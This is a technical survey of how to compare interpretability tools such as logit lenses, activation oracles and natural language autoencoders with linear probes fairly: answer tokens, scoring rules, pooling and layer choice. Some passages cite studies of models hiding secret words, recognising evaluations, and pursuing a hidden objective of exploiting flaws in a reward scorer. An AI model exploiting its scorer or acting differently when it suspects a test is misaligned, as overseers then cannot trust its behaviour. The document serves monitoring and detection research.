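The same activations can give a lens a high or a low score, depending on how the researcher counts a correct answer.

The answer tokens matter most. A vocabulary may have separate tokens for "true", "True" and "true" with a space in front, and the model may favour "correct" or "yes" instead. The favoured word may even be in another language: *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) found that Llama-3's activations are often closest to English tokens when the model processes Chinese text. One remedy is to add up the probabilities of a whole set of tokens for each label:

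*s* = log Σ *p*(tokens for "yes") − log Σ *p*(tokens for "no")

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a related score, the J-lens probability of sets of words connected with testing or deployment. AUC measures how well this score predicts the model's behaviour.

Answers with several tokens need their own scoring rule. Scoring only the first token works if that token identifies the answer, but "North" doesn't distinguish North Korea from North Macedonia. Billa suggests applying the lens at each step as the model writes the answer and averaging the results. Tokenisation can also cause errors. Mistral's tokenizer splits a digit into a space marker and the digit, and Billa had to correct code that looked for the marker.

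A top-1 score requires the correct answer to rank first in the whole vocabulary, and a top-10 score requires it to rank in the first ten. Neither is comparable with the accuracy of a probe that chooses between two labels. If the correct answer is "Paris" and the lens ranks it 40th and "London" 90th, the lens fails both tests even though it ranks the right city higher. For a comparison with a probe, the lens should choose from the same list of answers.

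Lenses are also more sensitive to the choice of layer than probes usually are. Billa tested the plain lens on Gemma-2-2B with five groups of prompts, including arithmetic, geography and sequences such as the days of the week. For all five, top-1 accuracy was zero up to layer 15 of 26, and most of the increase came after layer 18. A researcher who tested only the middle layer would have concluded that the lens recovers nothing. Taking the highest test score over all layers, on the other hand, overstates the lens's accuracy. As with probes, researchers should choose the layer using validation data, or use a range set in advance, as in the study of evaluation awareness.

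### Which methods to compare with a lens

The methods differ greatly in what they have learned from. These are the figures for activations with 4,096 dimensions:

| Method | Fitted numbers per layer | Unlabelled text | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0 | None | None |
| Tuned lens, full matrix | 16.8 million | Millions of tokens | None |
| J-lens | 16.8 million | 1,000 prompts | None |
| J++-lens | 16.8 million | 64 prompts in the version Petrowitsch and colleagues used | From other tasks |
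| Linear probe | 4,097 | None | From the task under test |

The plain lens should be compared with other methods that need no labels, such as an untrained verbalizer or a direct question to the target model. The researcher fixes the answer tokens, the layer and the wording of any question in advance, and scores every method by AUC. Models trained to hide a secret word suit this comparison because the answer is a single word. The tuned lens and the J-lens can be included if the report states how much text and compute they used.

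Once a researcher uses labels to choose tokens, a layer or a threshold, the lens is a supervised method with very few adjustable settings. The fair comparison is with a probe that gets the same labelled examples for both training and validation. Choosing these settings can also overfit. Suppose someone tries 20 pairs of answer tokens at 32 layers on 20 labelled examples. Even if all 640 combinations were independent and no better than chance, the best would typically classify 16 or 17 of the 20 examples correctly.

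A lens may beat a probe when labels are very scarce, because the lens's direction is already fixed. With many labels, the probe has the advantage because it can learn that direction or a better one. Comparing them at only one number of labels therefore can't show which method is better in general.

### Seventy-two tests of what a lens can read

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 12 tasks on each of six models, giving 72 model-task pairs. The tasks included naming a country's capital, an object's colour and a word's first letter. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. For nearly all tasks, a lens passed if, at its best layer, the correct token was in its top ten for more than 10% of examples.

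| Simplest method that could read the answer | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61 |
| Tuned lens | 1 |
| Two-layer probe | 5 |
| None of them | 5 |

The last three counts may be slightly off. Nadaf lists first letters on the instruction-tuned Llama under both the tuned lens and the probe, and names only 10 of the 11 pairs that the logit lens failed on.

The two-layer probe has one hidden layer of 1,024 units and was the only one of the three methods trained on task labels. To check its selectivity, Nadaf trained a second copy on the same activations after randomly reassigning the answers among the inputs. The real probe had to beat this copy by at least 0.05. Nadaf tested both on inputs held out from training, so the copy could not succeed by memorising them. The copy's score therefore mainly shows how well a probe can do by guessing common answers.

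Without this control, the probe would have passed on colours for all six models. The real probe had the right colour among its top ten in 82% to 88% of cases, but the copy reached 88% to 99%. There are so few common colours that ten guesses cover almost all of them.

Nadaf applied no such control to the lenses. If the ten highest-ranked tokens at some layer are all colours, the lens passes the test for almost any object. The lens passed for colours on the instruction-tuned Llama and the base Gemma, so the 61 successes may include cases in which it found only the expected kind of answer rather than the correct answer.

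The tuned lens in this study was also much weaker than the usual one. Nadaf let it only rescale and shift each coordinate separately, which takes 8,192 parameters per layer instead of 16.8 million, and trained it to match the final activation instead of the final prediction. This lens can't move information between coordinates, so it would fail on the three-dimensional example too. Its single extra success is therefore weak evidence of what a full tuned lens would add.

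For the five pairs that only the probe could read, Nadaf concludes that the model encodes the answer nonlinearly. The experiment can't establish this because it didn't include a trained linear probe, and the answer could instead lie along a linear direction that the output matrix doesn't pick up. On first letters with the instruction-tuned Gemma, the lens scored 0.08 and the probe 0.91 (against 0.35 for its control), so the activations clearly contained the information in some form.

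### Steering without a readable answer

Nadaf also tested steering, which means changing a model's activations during a run to change what it writes. Nadaf steered with a function vector, which is the average last-token activation on prompts with 15 worked examples of a task minus the average on prompts without examples. Nadaf added this vector at one layer and reported the best accuracy over all layers and eight strengths. Steering passed the 10% mark in 68 of the 72 pairs, including 10 in which the logit lens had failed. In three pairs, the lens recovered the answer but steering failed.

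The gap was most striking for capitals on the base Llama, where steering at layer 4 produced the right answer 88% of the time but the lens never scored above 0.056. Nadaf interprets function vectors as instructions for a computation. On this view, the vector specifies the task of naming the capital, and later layers compute which city that is. Projecting the vectors through the output matrix supports this interpretation, because the highest-scoring tokens were mostly meaningless fragments, even for vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy.

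Some of the gap comes from the scoring, however. Steering was counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the model's first few tokens, usually five, whereas the lens was scored only on the next token. At the last layer the lens is the model's own prediction, so reading the steered activations there should have recovered most of the capitals, but the highest lens score after steering was 0.078. Most likely, the answer came a few tokens later or started with a different token from the one scored. The steering score for first letters is also lenient because a single letter can easily appear by chance in three tokens of text.

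### Using the lens to predict steering

At every layer, Billa measured the top-1 accuracy of the logit lens and the accuracy of a nonlinear decoder, which adds a learned correction to the activation before applying the same output matrix. The decoder has a hidden layer of 512 units and is trained on 80% of the prompts with their correct answers. The gap between the two accuracies is meant to show how much information the layer contains in a form that the output matrix can't yet decode.

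On Gemma-2-2B, the gap at the best layer ranged from 0.14 for word transformations, such as opposites and plurals, to 0.72 for geography, where the decoder scored 1.00 and the lens 0.28. From both measurements together Billa derives a rule of thumb:

1. If the decoder fails, the concept is not yet in the activation and no steering method will work.
2. If the decoder succeeds and the lens fails, adding a difference of means won't work, although a nonlinear method might.
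3. If the lens succeeds, adding a difference of means should work.

To test the rule, Billa took the average activation for prompts with a chosen answer, subtracted the average for the other prompts, and added the difference to the activations of those other prompts. He then measured how much the probability of the chosen answer rose. Across up to 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the lens's peak accuracy predicted the largest rise well, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 on five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that the lens can't read and that barely respond to steering. Without them, the correlation dropped to about 0.5 on the two weakest models but stayed above 0.8 on the other three.

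So most of the predictive power comes from the lens, and the gap helps explain failures. What the gap measures is also uncertain, because Billa ran no control with shuffled answers. The decoder already found the next item in a sequence for most prompts at layer 1. It may have learned by itself that "Thursday" follows "Wednesday", in which case the activation needs to contain only the last word of the prompt.

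The two studies seem to disagree about where steering works. Nadaf got the best results for capitals on Llama at around layer 6, long before the layers where a lens could decode anything, while Billa found almost no effect until the layers where the lens began to succeed. This is probably because they added different kinds of vectors. Nadaf's function vectors describe a task, which the model needs many later layers to carry out. Billa's vectors stood for particular answers, such as "November", and had to reach the output matrix in a form it could map to those answers.

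### Information that the model uses

In Billa's experiments, a logistic regression classified the concepts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including the earliest ones, where steering had no effect. For sequences, steering at the probe's best layer raised the probability of the chosen answer by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. The difference was much smaller for arithmetic (0.113 and 0.130), so the layer where a probe does best isn't always a bad place to steer.

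The tuned lens was also more accurate than the plain lens but no better for choosing which layer to steer. For geography at layer 22, it raised top-1 accuracy from 0.26 to 0.70. The plain lens picked the best layer for steering, or one almost as good, in four of the five groups of prompts, while the tuned lens did so in only one. Billa's explanation is that the added vector must eventually pass through the output matrix, which is what the plain lens tests. The same explanation limits what the finding shows, because near the end of the network, a vector that the output matrix maps to "November" will raise the probability of "November" whether or not the model normally relies on that direction.

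Bhalla and colleagues found a similar advantage for lenses when they edited activations to make a model write about a simple topic. Edits based on the logit lens generally worked better than edits based on probes or sparse autoencoders, but a plain prompt worked even better. The test suits the lens because it counts mentions of a topic, and the lens direction is defined by the words the model is meant to produce.

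Steering experiments don't settle whether the model uses the information a probe decodes. Steering may fail because the vector was wrong for that layer or because later layers overwrote it. If it succeeds, the researcher may have added information that the original activation didn't contain. For example, Nadaf's function vectors carry the effect of worked examples into prompts that have none. This shows that the model can follow such an instruction when it is added, but doesn't show that the model was already following it.

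Activation patching comes closer to testing whether the model uses the information in an activation, because it replaces the activation with one the model computed on another input. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, did this with words such as "bank" in two different senses. In late layers, the activations for the two senses became more alike by cosine similarity, while the predictions drawn from them differed most. Swapping these late activations changed the model's predictions, so the small remaining differences mattered. This evidence is weakest at the last layer, where swapping the activation necessarily swaps the prediction. Patching at earlier layers is more informative, because the later layers may or may not use the difference.

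## Getting a comparable score from methods that answer in words

Probes and lenses return numbers, but verbalizers return text, and the rule for turning that text into a score can determine which method scores higher. Which rules make sense depends on how the verbalizer works.

### Patching an activation into an untrained copy

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, use a language model to explain activations without training it for the purpose. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the country's largest city can be decoded from the activation at "States" in a passage about the United States. The steps are:

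1. Run the target model on the passage and store the activation *h* at "States" from one layer.
2. Give the verbalizer, usually a copy of the target model, the prompt "The largest city in x".
3. At a chosen layer of the verbalizer, replace the activation at "x" with *f*(*h*) and let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Let the verbalizer write up to 20 tokens and check whether they include "New York City".

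*f* leaves *h* unchanged if the two models are the same, and is usually a learned affine map if they differ. The logit lens is the special case in which the researcher inserts *h* at the last layer, so only the model's final steps act on it.

In the example, the activation may encode only "United States", and the verbalizer's later layers may supply the city. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that these layers can add information, and claim only that the answer can be decoded from the activation with the layers' help. This is the same problem as with a high-capacity probe, but with a whole language model in place of the hidden layer.

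### Training a model to answer questions about activations

An ordinary model has never received a middle-layer activation in one of its early layers, so it may handle one badly. LatentQA tuning, called LIT in earlier comparisons, fine-tunes the verbalizer to handle such activations. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, each training example consists of an activation, a question and an answer. A proprietary language model writes a control prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, a question about that prompt, and the correct answer. The verbalizer then learns to give that answer from the target model's activations. Bauer and colleagues object that these questions ask about prompt details the activations may not contain, which could teach the verbalizer to guess.

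Karvonen and colleagues trained activation oracles on the same data plus yes/no questions from seven classification datasets and the task of predicting nearby tokens. The placeholders in the oracle's prompt are question marks, as in "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" After the verbalizer's second layer, the vector *hᵢ* at placeholder *i* becomes

*hᵢ*′ = *hᵢ* + ‖*hᵢ*‖ *vᵢ* / ‖*vᵢ*‖

where *vᵢ* is the target model's activation. If *hᵢ* = (3, 4) and *vᵢ* = (0, 20), their lengths are 5 and 20, so the method adds (0, 5) and gets (3, 9). With *vᵢ* = (0, 2) the result would be the same. The oracle therefore receives the direction of an activation but not its length, while a probe on raw activations gets both. Rescaling the probe's inputs to unit length shows whether this matters.

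LIT replaces the placeholder's vector instead of adding to it. Karvonen and colleagues found that replacement made activations grow excessively during training. When Bauer and colleagues increased the strength of the added vector, their oracle's score on tests for hallucination rose from 79% to 85%, so the tuning budget should include a search over strengths.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

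Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt in which the activation, rescaled to a set length, replaces the embedding of one token. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the description and produces a reconstruction *ĥ*. The verbalizer's reward is

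*r* = −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Reinforcement learning makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict *h* from the text. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h̄* is the mean activation and E the average over activations. Always returning the mean gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from the mean and the average squared error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

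The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.6 to 0.8. Before reinforcement learning, both models in an NLA learned from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This first stage typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. NLAs need no task labels, but their budget includes these summaries from a strong model.

A high FVE doesn't make a description true, so it can't replace a test on labelled examples. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so there was little sign that the two models had developed a private code. But as the FVE rose during training, the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat and the writing got worse.

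### Turning an edited description into a steering vector

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions are related to what the model does next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it had completed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model with the difference:

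Δ = *ĥ*_edited − *ĥ*_original

*h* → *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

where *α* sets the strength. The steering worked roughly half the time. At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but some completions were garbled and fewer than 80% ended in either word. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on Opus 4.6.

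Because the edited description contained the word "mouse", the vector might simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that increased the share of odd answers more than a random vector did. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the model's public interface.

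Both experiments are evidence that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model. But they can't replace a comparison on labelled data, because they don't provide a score for each example and a researcher could also steer with a linear probe's direction.

### The margin between "yes" and "no"

For a yes/no property, a researcher can ask an oracle the question and read its token scores just before it answers:

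*s* = score of "Yes" − score of "No"

Ranking the examples by *s* gives an AUC, just as with a probe. The AUC depends only on this ranking, which is how the original oracle could have an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83 on the sycophancy task from Bauer and colleagues. Suppose the margins are −1 and −2 for two sycophantic replies, and −3 and −4 for two non-sycophantic replies. All four are negative, so the oracle always answers "No" and its accuracy is 0.5. But the sycophantic replies have the higher margins, so the AUC is 1, and a threshold of −2.5 would classify all four correctly. A probe avoids this problem because training sets its constant *b*, which serves the same purpose as the threshold.

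A rating scale with a fixed cutoff has the same weakness. Bai, in *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?*, asked oracles how likely it was that a conversation was an evaluation, and counted "likely" or "very likely" as a detection. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the oracle detected fewer than 5% of evaluations. It may still have given higher ratings to evaluations than to ordinary conversations, but the test couldn't show this because it included only evaluations. For the same reason, a method that always answered "very likely" would have scored 100%.

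The wording of the question also affects the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLAs into question-answering oracles and found that simple rewording raised or lowered scores by about 10%. Bauer and colleagues found that AUC was much less sensitive to wording than accuracy was. A researcher can choose the wording using validation examples or average *s* over several wordings fixed in advance.

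### Grading free text against a reference

If the correct answer is a single word or name, the researcher can search the output for it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) counts a single-word answer only if it appears as a whole word, so "dancer" doesn't count as "dance". Longer answers need a judge, usually another language model that compares the output with a reference.

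Either procedure can reduce each output to a 0 or a 1. For a yes/no property, the AUC is then

AUC = ½ (1 + true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose an NLA's descriptions mention deception for 30% of deceptive transcripts and 2% of honest ones. If the two classes are equally common, about 94% of the mentions are correct, but the AUC is only 0.64 because most deceptive transcripts get the same score as most honest ones. A probe gives each transcript its own score, so there are few ties. Generating ten descriptions per activation and using the share that mention deception as the score would break many of the ties, but would take ten times as much compute.

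Omissions are especially common with NLAs because they aren't prompted with a question. Bai had a judge check whether NLA descriptions of story-writing prompts answered questions about the story the model went on to write. The descriptions covered fewer than 5% of the questions. Counting the omissions as wrong answers would confuse what the verbalizer left out with what it couldn't read.

Graders also make mistakes. To measure whether Opus 4.6 represented a conversation as a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens and counted the transcript as positive if a grader flagged any of them. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. If a grader wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions, and its errors were independent, it would flag 39% of the transcripts that should be negative. The actual grader flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary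 coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations, so its false-alarm rate per description was probably much lower than 1% on those transcripts. The researchers call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary and recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

A judge can also miss the relevant part of a description. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used NLAs to find out what a model had learned in fine-tuning, such as giving risky financial advice. The descriptions typically began with the genre and format of the text and mentioned finance only in passing. The judge mistook the recurring format labels for the main finding. On a scale from 1 to 5, the NLA averaged 2.67 and an activation oracle 3.18, but some of this gap may come from how the judge read the descriptions.

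### Training a classifier on the descriptions

A researcher can use the probe's labels to train a classifier on the descriptions instead of grading them. The researcher generates a description for every training, validation and test activation, converts each description into word frequencies or a vector from a text encoder, and fits a logistic regression. This gives a continuous score with a fitted threshold, even for an NLA that takes no question.

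The description depends only on the activation and random sampling, so by the data processing inequality it can't contain more information about the label than the activation does. If a classifier trained on the descriptions still beats a linear probe, the verbalizer may have made the information easier to extract from a limited number of labels. Adding a small nonlinear probe to the comparison shows whether a method that uses much less compute can do the same.

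The classifier may also use wording that no reader would connect with the property. If descriptions of deceptive transcripts mention business emails more often, the classifier can score well even though no description mentions deception. NLA descriptions also sometimes quote the input, so a word-frequency classifier on the original text is a necessary control.

The three ways of scoring use different resources, in addition to whatever it took to train the verbalizer:

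| Score | Labels | Verbalizer runs | Other resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no margin | None, or some to choose the wording and threshold | One per test example, with no text to generate | Access to token scores |
| Grade against a reference | Reference answers for the test, plus hand-graded examples to check the judge | One generated answer per test example | A judge, including its knowledge and the tuning of its prompt |
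| Classifier on descriptions | The same as the probe | One generated description per training, validation and test example | A text encoder, if used |

With an NLA, 1,000 activations at 500 tokens each require half a million generated tokens.

### Multiple attempts

Researchers often mark Patchscopes correct if any of its attempts, one per layer of the verbalizer, contains the answer. If each of 32 attempts had a 5% chance of success and all were independent, the probability of at least one success would be

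1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81

In practice, the attempts overlap because neighbouring layers often produce similar outputs. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, a single attempt scored about 0.10, so 32 independent attempts would have scored 0.97. The actual score was 0.38, which is what four or five independent attempts would give. This estimate is rough because the single-attempt and 32-attempt scores came from different source layers, but even four or five attempts are a large advantage over one.

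This rule also affects the original comparison between Patchscopes and probes. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested both on 12 kinds of fact with GPT-J, and Patchscopes was significantly more accurate on six. It identified a company's chief executive 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the probe, a logistic regression. But Patchscopes was counted as correct if any insertion layer gave the right answer, while the probe had one guess. The probe could also choose only among answers in its training examples, which is a severe limit when nearly every company has a different chief executive. Half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples. When the task was to name an athlete's sport, where many athletes share an answer, the probe scored 53.8% and Patchscopes 46.3%, which was not a significant difference.

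Sampling several descriptions from the same activation raises the same issue. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore define two hit rates. Let *m*ₙₖ be 1 if description *k* of activation *n* contains the answer and 0 otherwise, with *N* activations and *K* descriptions of each:

HR = (1 / *NK*) Σₙ Σₖ *m*ₙₖ

HR_any = (1 / *N*) Σₙ maxₖ *m*ₙₖ

The plain hit rate measures how reliable a single description is, while HR_any measures how often someone reading all *K* descriptions would see the answer. With four independent descriptions and a plain hit rate of 25%, HR_any is 68%. Only the plain hit rate is comparable with a probe's single guess. A researcher who uses HR_any should count the probe as correct if any of its four highest-scoring answers is right, and should run a control with four attempts and no activations.

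### Vague and invented answers

The description "the model is working through a problem step by step" fits nearly any chain of thought, so a lenient judge may accept it every time. Bauer and colleagues scored how specific their oracles' descriptions were, and their improved training raised this score from 0.076 to 0.205, where zero is chance. But they initially counted more hallucinations after adding new training questions. They attribute this to the oracle making more specific claims, which are easier for a judge to find false. A comparison that counts only hallucinations would therefore favor methods that give vague descriptions.

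One safeguard is to grade each description against both its own reference and another example's. A vague description will score about equally on both. Blasi Núñez and colleagues made a similar check on models trained to hide a secret word. Their NLA often mentioned "book" whatever the secret was, so its high hit rate for the model hiding "book" was weak evidence that it had decoded the secret.

The details an NLA invents are often close to the truth. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were correct more often than names or quotations, and that claims recurring at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could check only claims about the input, so claims about the model's reasoning may be more or less reliable.

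An oracle's answer can come from its prompt rather than from the activations. One of Bai's oracles said a conversation might be an evaluation and gave the "specific layer mention" as its reason. The layer is named in the oracle's own prompt, not in the conversation. The released oracles, which were trained on more kinds of task, didn't make this mistake. Running the oracle without activations should reveal such errors.

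Bai had a judge extract predictions from NLA descriptions of story prompts and remove those that only restated the prompt. Of the rest, 60.8% matched the story the model wrote. This result is hard to interpret without a baseline of predictions made from the prompt alone, because anyone asked to predict a story about a lighthouse keeper might guess a storm and a ship in distress.

### Agreement across samples

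Sampling an oracle several times gives some indication of when to trust it. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per item on a secret-word task and kept an item only if at least eight agreed. This filter raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items remained.

The filtered oracle answered 19.4% of items and got 94.3% of those right, so it gave a correct answer on about 18% of all items, far fewer than without the filter. That can still be useful to an investigator who needs a few reliable leads. But it would be unfair to compare 94.3% with the accuracy of a probe that must answer every item. The probe should also be scored on only the 19.4% of items where it is most confident, and the oracle's budget should include all ten samples.

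Filtering by agreement between samples doesn't protect against systematic errors. A verbalizer biased toward the word "book" may produce it in all ten samples, so the filter would keep the error.

### Questions that nobody has labelled

A probe trained on a fixed set of labels can't give an answer outside that set. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used Patchscopes to follow how the open model Vicuna 13B processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". From the first two layers, Patchscopes produced a description of a country in the United Kingdom. From the next few, it produced descriptions of a country in Europe and then a royal title, and by layer 6 it described Diana herself. A probe would have needed all of these descriptions as classes before the experiment.

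NLAs don't require a question. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to prompts written in English. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before the prompt contained any plausible cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected, and then found, training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose replies had not. A probe might have detected the same thing, but nobody had a reason to train one. Once researchers know what to look for, a probe takes much less compute to run on every token than an NLA.

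A comparison on fixed labels can't measure this advantage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested it by having a language-model agent investigate a model whose hidden objective was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its replies. Agents with an NLA could identify the objective without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The result depends on the agent's skill as well as on the NLA. Probes are at a disadvantage in such a test, because training one requires the hypothesis that the agent is supposed to find.

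## Giving each method the same activations

An activation oracle may read the vectors of a whole passage, an NLA reads one vector at a time, and a standard linear probe reads only the last token's vector. A difference in their scores can therefore come from the activations they were given. To rule this out, researchers need to give every method the same positions and layers, or measure how much the extra ones affect the score.

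### How much a method reads

If activations have 4,096 dimensions, the amount read per example varies 250-fold between common settings:

| Activations | Calculation | Numbers read |
|---|---|---|
| One position, one layer | 1 × 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 50 positions, one layer | 50 × 4,096 | 204,800 |
| 50 positions, five layers | 50 × 5 × 4,096 | 1,024,000 |

Attention carries information forward, so one late activation can summarise much of the preceding text, but only in heavily compressed form. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* points out that reading several positions can recover information that no single position retains. The difference is smaller than the table suggests, because neighbouring positions share most of their context and activations at adjacent layers differ only by one layer's update. As a result, 250 vectors carry far less than 250 times the information in one.

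Where the activations come from matters as much as how many there are. Suppose the task is to predict whether a model will refuse a request. A method given the activation at the last token of the request has to predict the refusal before the model has written anything, while a method given a 50-token window that extends into the reply may only have to recognise the words "I'm sorry". *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the set of tokens a probe may read a "detection mask". A fair comparison applies the same mask to every method.

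Longer windows also make text inversion easier, even if they stop before the answer. Karvonen and colleagues noticed that text inversion from the full sequence could solve many of their classification tasks, so for two-thirds of the classification training examples they gave the oracle only a single activation.

More activations usually help an oracle. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, the full sequence beat a single activation on every task except Taboo, the secret-word game. On Taboo, an oracle trained only on LatentQA scored 4.4% with the full sequence and 21.6% with just the activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so a comparison using only the full sequence would have greatly understated its ability. On another secret-keeping task, inferring the user's gender, reading only the last ten tokens raised the main oracle's accuracy from 97.0% to 99.5%.

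### Turning many activations into one score

A linear probe that reads several positions needs a pooling rule to combine them. For activations *h*₁ to *hₙ* and weights *w*, the simplest rules are:

last token: *w·hₙ*

mean: (1/*n*) Σₛ *w·hₛ*

max: maxₛ *w·hₛ*

The last token works well when the model has summarised the relevant information by the end of the text. The mean uses every position but dilutes a signal that occurs in only a few. The max preserves such a signal, but one noisy token can distort it. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes a compromise that averages the scores within a short sliding window and takes the highest average. With a window of four tokens, a single score of 8 among zeros counts as 2, while four consecutive scores of 3 count as 3. Attention pooling learns the weight of each position from labelled examples.

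"Max pooling" can also mean taking the highest value of each coordinate across tokens and then applying the probe, which can give a different score. If two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) and *w* = (1, −1), the highest token score is 3. The coordinate-wise maximum is (3, 3), which matches neither token's activations and scores 0. Tillman and Mossing (2025) found in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* that coordinate-wise max pooling made probes on GPT-4o's raw activations worse but helped probes on sparse autoencoder features. This makes sense if a feature has its own meaning and a single raw coordinate usually doesn't.

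A probe should use the same pooling rule in training and testing. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token, then scored every token and kept the maximum. In every case, this gave a lower AUC than scoring only the last token. The paper notes that this shows a last-token direction doesn't transfer well to other positions, but doesn't show that a probe trained for max pooling would do badly.

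*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts while holding the texts, layer and type of probe fixed. The average AUC over three models was 0.780 for the best rule, which combines windows of tokens hierarchically, 0.770 for the mean, 0.764 for the last token and 0.748 for the max. Mean pooling beat the last token on Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B but lost to it on Llama-3.1-8B. The first token gave an AUC of 0.50, as expected, because it comes before any of the passage's content.

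These averages probably understate how much pooling can matter. On concepts of medium difficulty, the best rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. Several hard concepts had AUCs of about 0.4. Agarwal attributes this to limits in what the activations represent, but a lack of information would give about 0.5. The hard concepts use pairs of nearly identical passages with opposite labels, so the AUCs may have fallen below 0.5 because cross-validation split pairs across folds. A probe that had memorised one passage would then tend to misclassify the other.

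No pooling rule is best for every task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) detected environmental content best with the last token, and social and governance content best with max pooling. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found that averaging the last five or ten tokens was often competitive with the last token on one dataset but often worse on another. Researchers should therefore use validation data to choose the probe's pooling rule.

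### Fair pairings with a verbalizer

| Probe | Verbalizer with matching activations |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the last token | NLA or oracle given the last token's activation |
| Linear probe on the mean of 50 activations | Verbalizer given the same mean vector |
| Attention probe over 50 activations | Oracle given the same 50 activations |
| Linear probe that scores 50 tokens separately | NLA run on the same 50 tokens, with the results combined by the same rule |

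Comparing a mean-pooled probe with an oracle that reads all 50 vectors is only partly fair. Both get activations from the same positions, but averaging discards their order. Suppose a model's activation is (1, 0) when it reads a warning and (0, 1) when it deletes a file. The mean is (0.5, 0.5) whether the warning came before or after the deletion, while the oracle receives the vectors in sequence. In practice, the mean retains some information about order because each activation also reflects the text before it.

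If the mean-pooled probe matches the oracle despite this handicap, that is good evidence that the oracle's extra input didn't help on the task. If the oracle does better, an attention probe is worth trying next. A basic attention probe also ignores order, because its attention weights depend only on the vectors themselves, but EleutherAI's version adds a position bias.

A verbalizer trained only on activations from single positions may also handle a mean vector badly. A poor result could then reflect unfamiliar input rather than information missing from the vector.

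### One oracle, three verdicts

Bauer and colleagues had an oracle explain why Qwen3-8B was about to revise its reasoning, and the result depended on the size of the activation window. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation, well below the text-only baseline. It matched the baseline with about 20 activations and beat it with 50, scoring 2.10. A study that tested only one window size could have reported that oracles are worse than reading the text, equal to it or better, depending on the size.

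Bauer and colleagues argue that the short window is misleading because the reasons for a revision are spread over tens of tokens, so they use at least 20 tokens by default on their benchmark. They also found that hallucinations decreased roughly linearly as the oracle received more positions.

The oracle may have improved with the extra vectors because it decoded more of the model's reasoning, or because it reconstructed more of the text. Running the text-only baseline on just the last 1, 20 and 50 tokens, as well as on the full text, would help to separate these explanations. If the baseline's score rose in the same way as the oracle's, the nearby words would be enough to explain the gain.

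### Choosing layers

Reading layer 22 of Qwen3-8B instead of layer 18 improved the oracle's score on Bauer and colleagues' benchmark by 0.025, and reading layers 21 to 25 together improved it by 0.05. Choosing a better layer doesn't increase the number of vectors, whereas reading five layers requires five times as many and longer training. Bauer and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit is available from a single layer at about 65% of the model's depth, though the best depth may vary. To test whether an oracle makes better use of five layers than a probe does, one can train the probe on the five activations joined into a single vector of 20,480 numbers.

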